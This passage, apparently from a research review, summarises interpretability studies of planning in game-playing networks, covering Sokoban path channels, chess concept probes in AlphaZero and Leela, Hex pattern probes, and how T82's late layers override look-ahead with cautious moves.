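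|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are little evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output and hold only the next move. The box-movement result matters more, since it shows that the agent acts on the stored routes. It is only a few points better than the probe's, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement over the probe is much larger for the agent-movement channels. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They say the agent-movement channels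 still score low because these channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was pushing one.

The researchers also used their account to repair a failure on larger boards. DRC had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer wall. To run it on larger ones, they replaced the last part of the network, which fits only the original size, with a small probe that reads the next action from the third layer. With this change, the network solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 squares but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. It failed because training had made the kernels only as strong as a small board requires, so activations in the path channels shrank as the route grew, and the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares.

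Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 kept the routes alive for longer, and the network solved the 40 by 40 level. It also solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the unaltered network had failed on anything above 15 by 15. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4. Its appendix gives 1.2, and shows the plan at 1.4 trapped in a loop, with activations elsewhere changing chaotically.)

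The repair supports the diagnosis that routes fade with distance. It is less clear evidence for the role of particular kernels, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that feed the hidden state, and scaling only those of the path channels did not work as well.

These results come from a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more to see whether the results were specific to one training run. They used an automatic method that labels channels by how well they predict future moves, and found path channels, extension kernels and the winner-takes-all step in all four networks.

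### What the weights have not explained

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. Some may do very little, but the 10.5% loss from clearing the non-path channels suggests that a few of the unlabelled, entity or next-action channels carry something the account leaves out. The memory *c*, which the researchers set aside, also matters in some levels.

The largest gap in this explanation is how the network orders the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels show where each box will go, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how or when the network decides to switch. In earlier work with probes, editing the "next box" also rarely changed what the agent did. The order often decides whether a Sokoban level is solvable, so a significant part of the planning remains unexplained.

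Some choices also look arbitrary. Moving the player one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan even when the change does not affect which plan is best. A small bias like the one that favours "down" over "right" might explain some of these cases, but the researchers have not traced their causes.

This analysis took a lot of manual work. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several standard tools, including automated circuit discovery, which searches for the connections that matter to a behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. Neither worked well on this network. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they suggest using the agent as a test case for automating interpretability.

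The five networks also have the same design and play the same game. In a transformer such as T82, an attention head can connect any two squares in one layer, so a chess network that plans probably wouldn't need to extend its plans one square at a time.

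## Do chess networks pursue subgoals such as capturing the queen?

In Sokoban, the agent's routes from boxes to targets work as subgoals because each is an intermediate result that helps finish the level. In chess, the obvious subgoal to look for is winning the opponent's queen. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, so a player who wins the queen while giving up little in return will normally win the game.

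Saying that a chess network goes after the queen could mean three things. The network might only *represent* the possible capture, so that a probe can read it from the activations. It might also *value* the capture, so that representing it raises the network's estimate of its chances or makes the network more likely to take the queen. Or a component of the network might *pursue* the queen, which means that it is active before the capture is possible and steers the network's choices over several moves to bring the capture about.

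A network must represent and value captures to play chess well, so finding that it does either is weak evidence that it pursues them as subgoals. The fine-tuned T82 carries nothing over from one move to the next, so a component in it could pursue the queen only by becoming active again in each new position.

### Winning the queen and losing the game

A useful subgoal has to give way when it conflicts with the final goal. A well-known opening trap, the Légal trap, makes a simple test case. Chess notation numbers the moves in pairs, with White's first:

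```
1.e4 e5   2.Nf3 d6   3.Bc4 Bg4   4.Nc3 g6
5.Nxe5 Bxd1   6.Bxf7+ Ke7   7.Nd5 mate
```

Black's bishop on g4 attacks White's knight on f3, and White's queen stands behind it on d1. Moving the knight exposes the queen, but White moves it anyway and takes a pawn. If Black takes the queen, White's bishop takes the f7 pawn with check, and the king's only legal move is to e7. White's other knight then moves to d5, giving checkmate. White's three pieces cover every free square around the king, and Black cannot take the knight.

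Black is 1 point behind after losing the pawn, and taking the queen turns that into a lead of 8. If Black instead takes the knight with the d6 pawn, White's queen takes the undefended bishop on g4 and Black is still 1 point behind. Taking the queen is therefore 9 points better by material, but it loses by force, while taking the knight leaves a playable game.

To decline to capture the queen, a network has to connect the capture with a mate three moves later. That is within the look-ahead range Cruz found in T82, though a network might also have learned this trap as a pattern.

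### What AlphaZero's network represents

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated this kind of knowledge three years before the first look-ahead results for T82. They trained linear probes on each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network, and repeated this at many points over a million training steps. The probes tried to read about 200 concepts. The researchers took 93 of these from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and possible captures. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and scored each probe as

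*s* = 2 × accuracy − 1

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

McGrath and colleagues highlight the concept "can_capture_queen_opponent". They define it as true when the opponent can take the player's queen, so the probe detects a threat to the player's queen rather than a chance to capture the opponent's. They describe the probe's accuracy as high. Accuracy on queen captures rose over the first few layers, probably because information travels only a short distance across the board per layer, as in the Go network that Du studied.

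Another probe tested whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if the player passed. Its accuracy kept rising through the whole network, which the researchers take as a sign of at least one move of look-ahead.

These probes show that the network represents threats to the queen. Another result comes closer to showing that it assigns value to them. The researchers trained a probe on layer 10 to predict Stockfish's evaluation, then examined the positions where the probe was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's evaluation, White could take Black's queen.

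Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen because Stockfish searches further during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to evaluate half-finished exchanges itself. The probe had apparently picked up a sign in the activations that the queen was about to be captured. This finding is about the probe's mistakes and doesn't show that AlphaZero's own value estimate rose.

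### How a queen gets its value

To study the value estimate directly, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict it from the pieces on the board. If *d*ₖ is the difference between the two sides' numbers of piece *k*, their formula was

*v* ≈ tanh( Σ *w*ₖ · *d*ₖ + *b* )

and they fitted the weights *w*ₖ again at each stage of training. The weights came close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. In a similar analysis with broader concepts, material started to matter at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps onward.

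Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, saw a similar order in games between successive versions of the network before he saw these results. In his view, the version trained for 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material but underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version trained for 64,000. The version trained for 128,000 steps better judged which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended, and won with the extra material. So the network seems to have learned what the pieces are worth before it learned when an attack matters more than material.

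The queen's average weight does not show whether the network correctly evaluates positions where capturing the queen loses. Suppose the formula adds 0.1 for each point of material and *b* is zero. Just after Black takes the queen in the Légal trap, the formula gives tanh(0.1 × 8) ≈ 0.66, a large advantage for Black, but the correct value is −1. Such positions are rare, so the queen's weight would stay high even if the network evaluated all of them correctly.

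To test whether the network uses concepts such as a possible queen capture, McGrath and colleagues suggest editing the activations that encode them and checking what changes in later layers. They warn that this could put the network into a state unlike any it normally enters. Changing the board instead is also difficult, because altering one concept often alters others.

### Concepts that span several moves

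In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the concepts behind whole sequences of AlphaZero's moves. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts. The final goal is always the result of the game, but they assume that a plan also has "instrumental goals", such as capturing a particular piece. This assumption guided their method, so the method can't count as evidence for it.

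The sequences came from AlphaZero's external search. For each position, the search provides a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations for the position at depth *t* on the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ those for an inferior line. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in the activations that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every depth *t*

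‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small makes most entries zero. The direction then represents something more present throughout the good line than throughout the bad ones. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Such a direction could mark progress towards winning a queen. But the external search found the line of moves, and the network evaluated each position in it separately. The method therefore can't show that the network represents the later moves when given only the first position. Jenner and colleagues tested for this in T82.

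To test whether such directions affect the choice of move, the researchers added each theme's direction to the network's activations on strategic puzzles, using 100 positions per theme. The network then found more of the correct moves, especially when the direction had also accurately separated new examples of the theme. This is evidence that the network uses the concepts, but it concerns single moves and strategic themes such as vacating a square.

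The main aim of the study was to find concepts that people could learn. The researchers kept directions that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to improve, and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
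|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and the researchers say the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The improvement suggests that the examples shared something an expert could learn, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero's network pursues the same thing from move to move.

One of the puzzles leads to a slower version of the Légal trap. White moves a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6. Later in AlphaZero's calculated line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. The value of the queen again depends on what follows, but here the external search calculated the consequences.

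In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied a related method to an older Leela network. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that better and worse lines of play share from the features that differ between them. One feature, picked out by hand, seemed to mark threats by rooks, and another seemed to concern protecting pieces.

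A probe using all the features had an F1 score of 0.578 at telling the better lines from the worse ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common, so this is weak evidence that the network represents parts of a plan. The main experiments give no evidence that it pursues one, because they read the features without editing them.

### Near and distant aims in Hex

A network might use different parts to process a capture it can make now and one it can only prepare for. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference in a network that plays the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. Players learn useful patterns, such as the "bridge", in which two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one,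 the player fills the other.

The researchers called a pattern short-term if using it was enough to win the game, and long-term if the player would still have to connect it to the edges. They made 2,500 boards for each pattern and trained probes on every layer of an AlphaZero-style agent. For comparison, they trained the same probes on boards with shuffled cells.

The probes detect short-term patterns best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may be clearest late in the network either because recognising that a pattern wins requires information from the whole board, and so more layers, or because this information directly determines the next move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the layers of T82 also differ in emphasis, with the late ones increasingly favouring safe moves over aggressive ones. A component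 that prepares a queen capture might therefore be easier to find in the middle of a chess network than at the end.

The Hex study also tested whether the agent could use the patterns. On boards where it had to complete a pattern or lose, the trained agent succeeded with every pattern that helps to connect pieces. But it filled useless cells in 25% of the tests for that mistake. The researchers suggest that the agent may have no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result. Similarly, a chess network with an easy win might not capture an available queen, because it would win either way.

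Lovering and colleagues did not edit the activations to connect the two kinds of test. They say their results do not establish a causal link between the patterns the probes detected and the agent's use of them.

### Opening up a newer Leela network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about queens. It examines BT4, a Leela network that has the same number of layers as T82 (15) but more activations per square. In a single pass, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

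Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a part called an MLP, which processes each square separately. Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because networks tend to store many features as overlapping combinations of neurons. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a *sparse replacement layer* for each part, a second network that imitates the part's output using only a few features at a time. For the MLP, it computes

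*z* = TopK( *Ex* + *b* )

*ŷ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *x* is the input for one square, *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. TopK keeps the largest *K* numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each layer has 16,384 possible features, and 30 of them are active on each square. The output *ŷ* should match the original MLP's output.

The replacement for attention works similarly, but each feature also collects information from other squares:

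*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · ( *w* · *x*ⱼ )

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square *j* to square *i*, so researchers can see, for example, that a feature active on h7 depends on a bishop on d3.

The replacement layers all explain more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs, but attention in the middle layers is particularly hard to reproduce. The features are still easier to interpret than neurons. Three chess players rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistent their active squares were. The averages were 4.15 for MLP features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for neurons.

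To check an interpretation, Lin and colleagues turned it into a rule that a program could apply to a board. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. Several of the features they labelled involve a queen:

| Layer | What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
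| 0 | The opponent's queen, using information from the player's own queen | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | A square where the player's queen could give check next to the enemy king | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| 1 | A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | The player's own rook or queen, about to be lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| 5 | A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
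| 13 | A square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 13 | A pawn capture that gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |

The last feature sounds most like a component for winning the queen. When it is active, the rule holds about three-quarters of the time. But it is inactive on more than 90% of the squares that fit the rule, perhaps because several narrower features each cover some of them. Its label is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues call it "Eat Opp.Pawn and check target/capture queen", but in their main example it is active where a pawn capture gives mate, so its activity there is unrelated to winning a queen.

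All these features describe pieces, squares and threats. The table shows that BT4 represents a good deal of information about queens. To tell whether it values or pursues capturing them, researchers need to change the features and see what happens.

### A mate that the network nearly misses

In the main example, White can give mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7). BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%. Its top move is a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and a queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%. A feature for queen exchanges is active on White's queen, so the capture on d7 probably takes Black's queen. If so, the network gives an exchange of queens almost as much probability as an immediate win.

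Lin and colleagues first looked for the features that support the mate. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen once the queen reaches h7, and three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of Qxh7 from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%.

Another feature marks squares that a black rook defends along its row. In this position, the rook on f7 defends the knight on g7 but not the pawn on h7. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.3%. BT4 therefore uses information about both the attack and the missing defence.

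They then looked for the source of the network's hesitation, and found it in White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing that pawn from the board raised the probability of Qxh7 to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the single feature that detects it on g2 had almost the same effect:

| Move | Original probability | Probability without the pawn feature | Change in raw score |
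|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7, mate | 28.8% | 90.6% | +1.49 |
| Pawn takes on g7 | 35.8% | 1.2% | −3.05 |
| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.28% | −4.19 |

According to Lin and colleagues, because the pawn protects White's queen on h3, the network treats the position as stable and is less sensitive to the immediate win. They call this "defensive fixation". As evidence, they report that removing the pawn feature weakened the queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%.

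But this accounts for only a small part of the change. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of Qxh7 by just 3.6 percentage points, compared with nearly 62 points from removing the pawn feature. It also made the capture on d7 2 points more likely. If the feature represented a goal of exchanging queens, subtracting it should have made the exchange less likely. The feature seems closer to a sign that White's queen is safe where it stands, because its strength has a correlation of 0.52 with whether the queen is protected.

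This is only one position, and it is unusual because the network solves nearly all mates in one. It does show that a feature's name can be misleading, since a feature that is active during queen exchanges doesn't necessarily promote them.

### Different features for different moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind BT4's two favourite moves across many positions. They removed each active feature in turn to see how much this changed a move's probability, and kept the 100 most influential features for each move. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two sets, their overlap is

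*O* = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

The average overlap was 7.05%. With 100 features in each set, *n* shared features give an overlap of *n* / (200 − *n*), so 7.05% corresponds to about 13 shared features. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%, which is less than one shared feature. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. It was largest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square.

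The low overlap suggests that BT4 evaluates different moves largely in parallel. Part of this overlap result probably comes from the network's design, since BT4, like T82, scores each move from its own two squares. The result is also weak evidence about subgoals, because the two best moves in a position may serve different aims. A component that pursued the queen should contribute to moves that serve that aim at different times, such as the move that prepares the capture and the capture itself. Lin and colleagues did not compare such moves.

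Some features in BT4 do connect a present move with a later one. In a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues described, several rook-attack features are active on h4. A feature in layer 14 carries information from there to g6, where the knight will land. In another position, BT4 marks h7 as a square its knight can defend and passes this information to the square where the knight must go first.

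So BT4 can choose a move because it prepares a later result, an ability it would need to pursue subgoals. In these examples, the result is giving or preventing mate, and the analysis covers only one choice in each. BT4 might choose moves that prepare to win a queen in the same way, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### How to test for pursuit

The simplest way to win a queen over several moves is to fork the king and queen. The opponent has to deal with the check, and the player then takes the queen. Litman's experiments on Maia-3 come closest to isolating a component for this tactic, because they identify attention heads that become more influential on forks as the skill setting rises.

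Litman also altered the boards so that the same move gave only a check or attacked only the queen. For knights, raising the skill setting shifted the computation 0.86 layers deeper for the full fork, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined, so the network may treat a fork as more than a check plus a threat to the queen. But these experiments measure the score that a network that imitates people gives to one move, and they don't follow the game until the queen is captured.

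A limited search turned up no study that isolates a network component that pursues the capture of a queen over several moves. Taufeeque and colleagues make the related point that earlier work on concepts in chess networks identifies what the networks represent without analysing the algorithm they learned.

Researchers could use existing tools to test whether a chess network pursues capturing the queen as a subgoal. They would need positions where the best line wins the queen on the player's second or third turn and where winning it changes the likely result of the game. The tactics that win the queen would vary across these positions. Comparison positions would have equally long lines that win a rook or give mate. In half of the positions, the researchers would look for a feature or direction that is active before the queen can be captured, whatever the tactic and wherever the queen stands,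 which would rule out a detector for knight forks.

In the other half, they would weaken this candidate and check whether the network stops choosing moves that prepare to win the queen but still finds those that win a rook. They would also strengthen it to see whether the network starts choosing a slow route to the queen over other good moves. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network. Edits to features for attacking moves in general would show whether the candidate is specific to queens.

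The researchers would then have to continue the game, repeating the edit before each of the player's moves while the opponent tried different defences. If the component makes the network pursue the queen, strengthening it should lead to more queen captures over the next few turns, even when the opponent blocks the original tactic and the network has to find another.

A variation on the Légal trap could test whether a network drops the subgoal when it conflicts with the final goal. If Black's pawn stands on c6 instead of c7, taking the queen is correct, because the pawn can capture the knight that would have given mate on d5, leaving Black with a large lead in material. Researchers could build many such pairs from less familiar positions. If the final goal controls the subgoal well, the network should take the queen in one position of each pair and refuse it in the other, even after researchers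 slightly strengthen the component. If a small increase makes the network take the queen and allow mate, the final goal controls the subgoal only weakly.

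## What happens when look-ahead and learned caution disagree?

The chess network T82 often plays too cautiously. In thousands of puzzles, its earlier layers favour a winning sacrifice or capture, but its last layers replace it with a safer move that gives up the win. Sandmann and colleagues found these cases by reading out the move T82 would choose if it stopped after each layer. They then tested whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles or something else had overridden it.

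### Reading a move out of every layer

A transformer normally turns its activations into an answer once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to the activations after an earlier layer. Researchers first used it on language models, where it produces a next-word guess after each layer.

The method suits networks in which each layer simply adds something to a running total. T82 also rescales the total after every addition. Its attention parts compute

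*h*′ = LayerNorm( α · *h* + Attention(*h*) )

where *h* is the list of activations on a square and α is a constant, about 2.34. LayerNorm shifts and scales the numbers to a standard range and then applies learned weights. The MLP in each layer does the same with its own output. Activations taken from layer 7 have therefore missed the rescaling in layers 8 to 14, and the policy head isn't built to read them in that form.

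Sandmann and colleagues solved this by sending the activations through the remaining layers with the attention and MLP outputs set to zero, so that those layers only rescale the activations. They also removed the constants that LayerNorm adds, although keeping these constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out two weaknesses of the lens: it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the output expects, and its results are only correlational. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave implausible predictions for some language models, and instead trained a small translator for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues avoided trained translators because these learn to reproduce the network's final answer, and so would tend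 to hide the disagreements between layers that the team wanted to study.

### From captures to a sacrifice

Their main example of a solved puzzle resembles the earlier knight sacrifice, with the colours reversed. Black's knight moves to g3 with check, White takes it with the h-pawn, and Black's rook mates on h6. T82's favourite move changes many times on the way to this solution:

| After layer | Favourite move | Its probability | Probability of the sacrifice |
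|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| 5 | Rook takes on e5 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| 7 | Knight to g3, the sacrifice | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 14 (final) | Knight to g3, the sacrifice | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The early layers favour captures. Layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, probably because queen checks are often worth considering. After layer 12, the favourite is the rook move that gives mate in the solution, but two moves too early.

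To measure how good these intermediate choices are in general, Sandmann and colleagues treated each layer's policy as a separate player. Each pair of players met in 400 games, always playing their top move:

| Policy read after layer | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (the input alone) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The six layers after layer 5 add only 124 points, while the three after layer 11 add 1,151. Bots using these policies on Lichess showed the same late rise, from a blitz rating of 946 after layer 11 to 2099 for the full network. The steady improvement suggests that the lens extracts meaningful information from most layers, since garbled outputs wouldn't produce steadily stronger play.

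The ranking of moves changes less steadily. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In ordinary positions, τ started below zero, stayed low through the middle layers and rose sharply from about layer 12. In GPT-2 language models, it rose almost linearly. T82 is still reordering its moves in its late layers, so a good move can also drop out there.

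### Solutions that the network drops

A puzzle is "forgotten" if T82 ranks the correct first move highest after some earlier layer but not after the last one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from Lichess, using the same filters as for their 23,601 solved puzzles. T82 also had to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves had been played, which shows that it can follow the winning line once the first move is made for it.

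In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that at some point the player has less material, relative to the opponent, than at the start. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, but T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

In one of them, Black can force mate by taking on f1 with the queen. This move has a probability of 60% after layer 11 and 88% after layer 12. It then falls to 31% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where T82 gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8. In another, White can sacrifice a rook on g7 to win Black's queen. The sacrifice has a probability of 81% after layer 12 but 32% in the final output, behind a small king move at 53%.

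The value network's estimates seem to conflict with the choice of move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, T82's value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. For the rook sacrifice, White's estimated chance of winning is 99.5% after the sacrifice, while its estimated chance of losing is 91% after the king move.

These comparisons run the network again after the move has been made, which amounts to one move of external search. They therefore don't show that T82 already evaluates the original position as winning. On that position, its average estimated chance of winning is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. In the forgotten puzzles, the estimate rises to 75.6% only after the correct move.

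The low estimate fits the way T82 is likely to play. If π(*m*) is the probability it gives to move *m*, and *V*(*m*) the estimated chance of winning after that move, a consistent estimate for the present position would be

*V* = Σ π(*m*) · *V*(*m*)

Averaged over the forgotten puzzles, this sum is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move has an average probability of only 16.9%, but it contributes about 0.169 × 0.757 ≈ 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the total. The policy and the value estimate are therefore consistent with each other on the original position, but both are wrong.

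### Look-ahead still works in these puzzles

One possible explanation is that T82 never looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles and its earlier layers were right by luck. This is a serious possibility because early layers favour captures anyway. In the queen example, capturing on f1 was already the top move after layer 0, at 46%, before the network had done much computation.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the Jenner team's three experiments on forgotten puzzles. The correct move already had a low probability in many of these puzzles, so they chose altered positions that lowered the move's log odds by at least 1, rather than requiring a probability below 10%.

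Patching again had unusually large effects on the squares where the first and later moves land. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Look-ahead was present by this test in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use.

They also cut the single attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, much as in the original experiment. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, it reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still raising the probability of the mating move even though T82 would no longer play it.

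Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

These results show that look-ahead is active, but the earlier layers might still have favoured the right move for some other reason. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the favourite after layer 13. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other weights instead. Cutting both that one weight and the corresponding weight in L13H3, one of the further heads identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, raised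 the figure to 44.4%.

Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. Even so, the correct move still ranked first in more than half of the puzzles. Look-ahead clearly produced the right answer in some forgotten puzzles, but a simpler preference for captures and checks may have been enough in others.

### Measuring and reducing the caution

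To find out what the late layers prefer, the researchers used Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, which scores features such as king safety and threats separately. For each available move, they calculated how much a feature's score would change, Δ*c*(*m*), and averaged these changes using the layer's own move probabilities:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*)

Suppose a sacrifice worsens the player's king safety by 60 points and a retreat improves it by 40. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% and the retreat 30% scores 0.7 × (−60) + 0.3 × 40 = −30. If the next layer reverses the probabilities, it scores +10, so it is more cautious than the layer before it.

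Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy shifted towards moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift is consistent with quiet moves replacing sacrifices, but both changes could have a common cause. The researchers therefore tried to reverse the shift by steering the network.

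For each feature and layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that feature. Averaging over ordinary positions and all 64 squares gave a single direction *v* of length 1. The steered activations are

*h*′ = *h* + α · *N* · *v*

where *N* is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer. A negative α reduces the preference.

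The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, with α = −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 then solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, so its score rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting, steering recovered 71.7%.

The push is large, at half the length of a typical activation vector, so it needs to be compared with pushes in other directions. Pushes in fifty random directions, with their strength tuned in the same way, did much worse. The researchers also repeatedly chose the best feature, layer and strength on half of the general puzzles and tested them on the other half. A safety-related feature was best all 200 times.

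They also checked whether the steering simply favoured captures and checks, whatever the risk. Features that distinguished such moves well tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related features worked clearly better than expected from this tendency. The fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better than expected and helped only in the last layers.

Steering in layer 2 was nearly as effective as steering in layer 13. The correct move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer, so the early steering worked mainly by weakening the late override rather than by helping T82 calculate better from the start.

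This is good evidence that caution causes many of the failures. With steering, T82 also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not previously solved at any layer, so steering did more than restore abandoned solutions. A more aggressive network will find more winning sacrifices in a collection full of them, but it could also lose more ordinary games. The final layer overrides the correct move in these puzzles, but it also raises the network's rating by almost 600 points.

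### Did training ask for caution?

T82 learned to imitate the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also preferred safe moves in these positions, T82 would be doing what its training rewarded.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search that Leela uses to generate training data, with the original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the training target on average and was the search's top choice in 99.4% of the puzzles. These searches used T82, but T82 learned from data produced by an earlier network, so the real targets might have been somewhat less accurate. A small difference of this kind wouldn't change the result.

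The researchers then measured how far each policy was from the target, using the same −**π**ᵀ log **p** term that appears in AlphaZero's training formula:

| Policy read after | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Layer 14 (final) | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The final layer halves the error on solved puzzles but increases it on forgotten ones. The forgotten positions most likely never appeared in training. If they had, gradient descent would have pushed against the override. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 learned a preference for safety that suits the positions in its training games but carries over to unusual positions where it is wrong.

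So a component can compute the right plan without controlling the move, which also matters for whether such a component could count as an agent. Researchers who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted that T82 would play the sacrifice. If they had seen only the final move, they might have concluded that T82 couldn't find the sacrifice, which would often have been wrong too.

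### What external search repairs

In actual play, Leela's external search corrects most of these mistakes. At each position in its tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average value the search has found so far after the move, *P* is the probability the policy gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, Σ*N* is the total number of visits to all moves, and *c* sets how much the search explores. A low *P* delays the first visit. Once the search visits the correct move, the value network usually gives the new position a high score, which raises *Q*, and the search returns to the move.

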